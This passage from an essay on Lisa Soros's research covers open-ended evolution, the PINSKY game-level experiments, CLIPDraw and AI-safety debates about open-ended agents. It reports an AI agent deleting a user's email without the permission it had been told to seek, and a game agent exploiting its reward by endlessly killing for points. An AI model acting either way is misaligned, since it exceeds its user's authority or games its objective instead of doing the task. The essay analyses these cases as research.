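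The passage is the work of all three authors, and the essay does not attribute it to Soros in particular. None of her titles listed on dblp up to July 2024 is about AI safety.

The claim is modest because it compares the difficulty of two tasks without implying that either is easy. But the history cited to support it is mixed, since evolution produced human cruelty as well as kindness, and the artificial evolution in Tierra produced parasites.

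A more general objection is that open-ended processes are hard to predict or steer. Lehman helped develop this objection less than three years later. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguished what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents want. These can differ widely in an open-ended system. For instance, evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but people want sex and use birth control to avoid pregnancy.

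Ecoffet and colleagues argued that such gaps are not always bad, because nearly everything of moral worth in human life, such as justice and love, exists because people went beyond what evolution rewarded. That gives the essay's hope some support but makes it harder to act on, because a designer controls only the rewards and the surroundings.

The biological record that Ecoffet and colleagues reviewed is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to deal with another problem caused ecological havoc without solving it. They left open how human morality evolved, how likely that was, and whether evolved agents would respect the moral worth of people. The last question exposes a gap in the essay's example, since creatures in a gentle world might learn to cooperate with one another and still be indifferent to humans.

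They proposed experiments to make such questions testable. A researcher could pause an open-ended run, resume it many times from that point with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies drift apart. If the copies all ended up in similar places, the designer would have some basis for prediction.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of this objection in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues and argue that, because it requires novelty, a safety check made today may be of little use in predicting what the system produces later. They also reject the view that cooperation will emerge on its own and make these systems safe. Agents that coordinate well in a controlled setting may not do so over long periods with fewer constraints, and a group can amplify failures as well as prevent them.

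This is a good argument against testing a system once and then trusting it. It does not show that open-ended systems tend to become harmful, because something can be surprising and harmless. Sheth and colleagues themselves note that a loss of alignment does not follow from the definition alone. The definition also requires learnability, which continuous oversight could use.

Sheth and colleagues' real-world evidence is less direct. They describe an incident in which an AI agent began deleting a user's email after losing an earlier instruction to ask first. The failure was dangerous, but the agent was carrying out a task, not inventing new ones. Sheth and colleagues treat such agents only as forerunners of open-ended systems.

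One safeguard that Sheth and colleagues propose is close to Soros's own research. They suggest building safety constraints into minimal criterion coevolution, so that a candidate would presumably have to be safe as well as capable before it could reproduce. Such constraints may leave less room for change, since in the 2016 Chromaria experiments the world barely changed under the strictest criterion. Sheth and colleagues expect a similar trade-off and argue that no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once.

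### The essay in 2026

Soros and her co-authors could still write in 2017 that no general machine intelligence to rival a human's was within reach. They also asked whether a curious mathematician could give an open-ended system some axioms and have it keep producing interesting and surprising proofs.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and rewrites programs, has since found a new method for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. This took about a million iterations, according to Sheth and colleagues. But people had posed the problem and decided how to score the answers, so in the essay's terms the method is a new solution to an existing problem. A system of the kind the essay describes would also have to come up with the next problem worth solving.

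Today's language models came largely from training on human writing towards set objectives, not from evolution in an artificial world. This counts against the essay's stronger suggestion that open-endedness could be a prerequisite for AI. A defender could reply that the models learned from human culture, which the essay treats as an open-ended process.

Stanley and Lehman are now working on the missing part at Lila Sciences, a company that wants AI to run the whole scientific method in automated laboratories. Stanley began building an open-endedness team there in 2025, and Lehman was one of his first hires. The company's profile of the team, *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), names nine people, and Soros is not among them.

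Team member David D'Ambrosio says quality diversity is still the team's "bread and butter". Other projects combine open-ended search with large language models, for example by tracking the ideas a model has already suggested and asking for different ones. Lila's laboratories can then test ideas on real materials, such as mRNA medicines and quantum dots, which are crystals used in electronics. The team planned to publish a collection of papers in autumn 2026, along with a white paper on how to generate ideas, judge which are interesting, study how models represent them, and join hypothesis and experiment in an endless loop.

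For now, people at Lila still set the priorities. Thomas Sheppard, another member of the team, sees only "incremental or derivative creativity" in current systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has found more efficient ways to do certain calculations. He thinks transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough. Lehman is more hopeful because evolution, a simple algorithm without a brain, produced human beings. He, Stanley and Soros gave much the same reason in 2017.

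## Posts, research and community roles, 2017 to 2026

Soros took a teaching job before she had her doctorate. When she first stood for the ISAL board, in August 2017, she called herself "a new Assistant Professor at Champlain College", in Vermont, in her candidate statement (ISAL, 2017). Her subject there was computer science and innovation, according to her O'Reilly author page, *Lisa Soros*.

After a few years of teaching, she went back to research. In her next candidate statement, published by ISAL (2021), she mentions a postdoctoral post at New York University's Game Innovation Lab and then one at Cross Labs, part of the company Cross Compass in Tokyo. Her papers place her at New York University in July 2020, at Cross Labs in June 2021 and March 2022, and at Barnard College in New York in 2024.

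At Barnard College she was a Roman Family Teaching and Research Fellow in computer science. Barnard's undated profile, *Lisa Soros*, describes teaching that ranges from introductory programming to ethics and game design, aimed mainly at presenting programming as creative and playful. The profile was still online in mid-2026, but in September 2025 she had told ISAL members that she was "an independent researcher transitioning out of academia". That is the latest dated account of her position, and it doesn't include her plans.

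### Games that make their own levels

Most of Soros's research after Florida uses games. dblp lists papers on decks for the card game Hearthstone, a platform modelled on The Sims, a small version of RollerCoaster Tycoon and the evolution of spaceships. In *Video Games as a Testbed for Open-Ended Phenomena* (2021), written with Sam Earle and Julian Togelius of New York University, she proposed using games to study open-ended processes. Soros later cited that paper as an example of estimating complexity by compressibility. On this measure, the less a computer can compress the data for a city, the more complex the city is. Random noise cannot be compressed either, so this measure alone cannot distinguish complexity from disorder.

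PINSKY is the most developed of the game projects. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020) describe it in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* and adapted it from the POET algorithm. POET, which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley published in 2019, evolves rough terrain together with two-legged walkers that learn to cross it. Dharna and his co-authors wanted to know whether the same idea would work in games, where an agent may have to plan ahead and deal with enemies.

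Their main test was dZelda, a small maze game in which the player picks up a key and carries it to a door while monsters give chase. PINSKY works like this:

1. The run starts with one simple level and one untrained neural network to play it.
2. The program trains each network on its own level for a fixed number of practice games.
3. Every 10 rounds, every network tries every level. If a visitor beats the network that lives there, a copy of the visitor takes over. This is a transfer.
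4. Every 25 rounds, the program copies some levels and randomly adds, removes or moves objects in them. A new level that passes a playability test joins the population, with a copy of its parent's network.
5. Once the population has reached 30 levels, the oldest ones make way for the newest.

The playability test is a minimal criterion, like those Soros had studied in Chromaria. A level is too easy if a player that moves at random can win it, and too hard if a planning program cannot win it with 40 milliseconds of computation per move. The planning program tries out possible moves in a copy of the game before choosing one. POET could measure difficulty by how far a walker got, but some game levels are impossible to win, so PINSKY needs a separate player to check that a level can be won.

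At first the agents learned the wrong thing. The game gives a point for the key, a point for the door and a point for each dead monster, so killing can pay better than winning. One agent took the key, killed the monster and then went on swinging its sword forever. Dharna and colleagues therefore tried a different reward:

- R = 1 − n/L if the agent reaches the goal
- R = n/L − 1 if it dies
- R = 0 if it does neither

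Here n is the number of steps taken and L is the maximum, normally 500. An agent that wins after 100 steps gets 0.8, and one that dies after 100 steps gets −0.8. With one door per level, the share of playable levels that the agents solved rose from 64% to 90% in one run and 83% in another. When levels had several doors and the agent had to visit them all, the share rose from about 13% to 29%.

Dharna and colleagues also tested whether the hard levels were really hard. New networks trained from scratch on late dZelda levels, with the same number of practice games, failed. The researchers then trained new networks on an easy, a medium and a hard level in turn, all of which PINSKY had solved. They did five runs with dZelda and one with Solar Fox, a simpler coin-collecting game. Only the Solar Fox network solved the hard level, and four of the five dZelda networks got no further than the easy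 one. The researchers concluded that transfers are critical. That is plausible, though three levels provide much sparser training than the long series PINSKY works through.

No single agent could solve all of PINSKY's levels, and the levels don't look like a human designer's work. They rarely contain a continuous wall, for example. Progress also tends to slow, because mutations add more than they remove and the oldest, simplest levels disappear, so the remaining levels are often barely winnable. If a level starts the player next to a monster, for instance, the player must turn and strike at once, and very few networks do that. Each run took a week or two on a 32-core machine, so there were too few runs for statistics.

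### Which transfers matter

In the follow-up, *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, including Soros as last author, sorted the levels into "species" after each run and asked whether agents moved between species or only within them.

They described each level by six numbers: its doors, monsters, inner walls and keys, the steps from the start to the nearest key, and the steps from there to the door or doors. They then compared levels by cosine similarity, cos(v, a) = v·a / (|v||a|), which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. A level founds a new species if its similarity to every existing founder is below 0.85. For example, if a level has 1 door, 2 monsters, 3 walls, 1 key, 4 steps to the key and 6 more to the door, moving the key so that the distances become 12 and 2 produces a level with a similarity of about 0.72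 to the original, low enough for a new species. But doubling all six numbers leaves the similarity at 1, so a level and a much bigger, busier one can count as the same species.

Most transfers stayed within a species (66% in one run with several doors). But in the runs with a playability test, between 39% and 75% of the solved levels involved a transfer from another species, and Dharna and colleagues called such transfers rare but crucial. "Crucial" slightly overstates the evidence, because they never blocked only these transfers to see which levels would then stay unsolved. Elsewhere they describe the same percentages as the chance of solving a level *given* an outside transfer, which is a different quantity.

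Some of the individual cases are more persuasive. Level 80 was a copy of level 75 with a monster moved into the shortest path. No agent solved level 80 while it was in the population, but training on it produced the solution to the easier level 75, which no agent solved until the one trained on level 80 moved back to it.

Dharna and colleagues also removed the playability test, much as Soros had removed the minimal criterion from Chromaria. These are the percentages of levels solved, with each figure coming from a single run:

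| Levels | Original points | New reward | New reward, no playability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door | 62 | 90 and 83 | 61 |
| Several doors | 13 and 8 | 29 | 10 |

The values in the last column may have fallen partly because, without the test, impossible levels can enter the population and count as failures. More interestingly, the levels became less varied. One species took over most of the population, and in the run with several doors, 83% of transfers happened within it.

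In Chromaria, by contrast, removing the minimal criterion gave the widest spread of body colours. So a minimal criterion can raise or lower variety, depending on what mutation does without it. In PINSKY, mutation is biased towards adding objects, which may be why levels evolved without the criterion ended up alike. That is only a guess, because there was just one such run for each type of level.

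### CLIPDraw

At Cross Labs, Soros also co-wrote *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021), which presented a program that turns a phrase into a drawing without any training of its own. The program relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts an image or a phrase into a list of 512 numbers, and an image and a phrase that match should get similar lists.

CLIPDraw starts with curves scattered at random on a white background, 256 of them in the main comparison. Each curve has a colour, a thickness and three to five control points that set its shape. The program then repeats the following steps:

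1. It renders the curves as an ordinary image of pixels.
2. It makes several copies, eight in the main comparison, and randomly tilts and crops each one.
3. CLIP converts the copies into numbers, and the program compares them with the numbers for the phrase.
4. The program works out how a small change to each curve would affect the match, and adjusts all the curves to improve it.

It minimizes −Σ cos(t, v_d), where t is CLIP's list for the phrase and v_d is its list for copy d. If all eight copies have a similarity of 0.30, the sum is −2.40, and raising each to 0.31 brings it to −2.48. The fourth step depends on a renderer, invented earlier by Tzu-Mao Li and colleagues, that makes it possible to calculate how the pixels change when a curve moves. A drawing takes about a minute on an ordinary graphics processor.

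Without the tilting and cropping, Frans and colleagues got images that scored well with CLIP but looked like nonsense to people. Adjusting pixels instead of curves gave interesting textures but no coherent shapes. Restricting the program to curves helped because drawing recognisable shapes then became the easiest way to get a high score.

The number of curves controls the style. With 16, the program draws the Eiffel Tower as a few straight lines, and with many more it adds depth, shading and a background. It also responded to some prompts in unexpected ways. For "fast food" it drew hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers in a race, and for "self" it drew a body with several heads. Frans and colleagues warned against reading too much into such associations, which come from CLIP's training data and need not reflect human culture in general.

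Users had little control over the drawings and could not, for example, easily move a sailboat to the other side of the picture. Frans and colleagues tried adding phrases for the program to avoid. Penalising "purple" and "red" turned a Japanese gate green, but such phrases often had no visible effect. The researchers chose most of the published drawings to illustrate a point and did not measure quality with a panel of viewers, so the paper is better evidence of what the method can do than of how often it succeeds.

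The CLIPDraw paper appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *SVGEditBench V2* (2025), a benchmark for editing vector graphics (images stored as shapes instead of pixels), describes the mainstream way of producing them from text as the same kind of loop, in which a renderer turns the shapes into pixels and the pixels are scored. VectorFusion, by Jain, Xie and Abbeel, replaced CLIP's similarity score with one derived from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. DiffSketcher also uses an image generator of this type, according to the survey *From Fragment to One Piece* (2025). Instead of adjusting curves, a later method called NIVeL trains a small network that takes a point and returns the probability that it lies inside a shape, which is close to how a creature in Chromaria gets its body. Researchers were still citing CLIPDraw in 2026, for instance in *Render-in-the-Loop*.

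CLIPDraw is not open-ended, because someone else supplies the phrase and the program is finished when the drawing matches it. Whether such a system is creative is a separate question, and Soros had been asking how creativity and open-endedness are related since her doctorate.

### Creativity and open-endedness

At a workshop in 2016, Soros and Stanley raised three questions:

- Does creativity differ from open-ended evolution in any way that matters, or are they the same concept?
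- Is it useful to study the relationship between evolution and creativity formally?
- Could the methods that researchers use to assess creativity, especially in computers, help to identify open-ended evolution?

Soros, Adams and colleagues returned to these questions in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024). The five authors came from artificial life and from computational creativity, the field that tries to build creative programs. They reviewed the literature, met online eight times and grouped the connections they found.

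Researchers in both fields have trouble with definitions. By 1988 there were about 50 definitions of creativity. The standard one now requires a product or process to be new and valuable, and the philosopher Margaret Boden adds that it must be surprising. Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring a space of possibilities, and changing the rules of that space so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. A maze program that finds a new route is exploring, but it would have to become more than a maze program to change the rules of its space. Tim Taylor later drew on Boden's scheme to classify the novelties that evolution produces.

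The researcher Asiiah Song had proposed in 2022 that creativity and open-endedness are loosely equivalent. Soros and colleagues were not satisfied, because Song's argument rests on Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory that beauty is a matter of compressibility. Few people have accepted that theory, and it leaves out creative work that has nothing to do with beauty.

They gave no verdict of their own. They thought the two concepts had too much in common to be unrelated, but they did not aim to merge them, and they ended with more questions than they had started with. They asked whether open-endedness involves value at all and, if so, whether adaptive success is the right kind. They also asked whether an open-ended system must be independent of its programmer, as some people require of a creative one, and whether either quality makes a system harder to control.

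Another of their questions, which seems to come closest to separating creativity from open-endedness, is whether researchers in computational creativity would still call a system creative if it soon ran out of new and valuable things to make. Many people probably would, since a poet who wrote one good poem was creative when writing it. But nobody would call such a system open-ended, because an open-ended system has to keep producing new things. Value may also separate the two concepts, since the definition of open-endedness that Soros and Stanley used in 2014 does not require the novelty to be any good.

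If so, "are they the same?" is the easiest of the 2016 questions, and the answer is no. The third question is harder and more useful. The 2024 discussion offers limited hope of answering it, because computational creativity has no agreed measures either. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes an artificial world populated by language-model agents, still lists the matter as disputed among researchers.

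### Work for the artificial-life community

Soros's service to ISAL has lasted longer than any of her posts. She was vice chair of its student and postdoc group before joining the board in 2017, then spent four years as the society's secretary, running its mailing lists, meetings and elections. She chaired the programme committee for the 2020 ALIFE conference, was proceedings chair in 2021, and co-edited the proceedings in both years. Both conferences took place online.

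According to ISAL, its members re-elected her to the board in November 2025, when twelve people stood for six places. Board terms last four years, so this one should run until late 2029. ISAL says directors meet monthly, help with the conferences and take on a particular role in running the society.

Her aims have changed with her experience. In 2017 she wanted more conversation between disciplines at conferences and better materials for teaching artificial life. By 2021 she was more concerned with making conferences easier to organise and more accessible, and with giving members places to meet online between conferences. In her 2025 statement, she wrote that generative AI and other technology are changing academia and society. She wanted to keep documenting what organisers had tried at past conferences, and to understand "how best to preserve the unique culture of this community" as its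 systems evolve.

The first of these is practical, because ALIFE's organizers change from year to year and, without a record, each new team has to rediscover what worked. The second is less clear, because she did not say which parts of the culture she thought were at risk. Other candidates in the same election disagreed about how much attention the field should give to AI. Arend Hintze wanted the field to study what happens when people treat language models as if they were alive, while James Stovold hoped to spread "the good news that the world doesn't revolve around LLMs".
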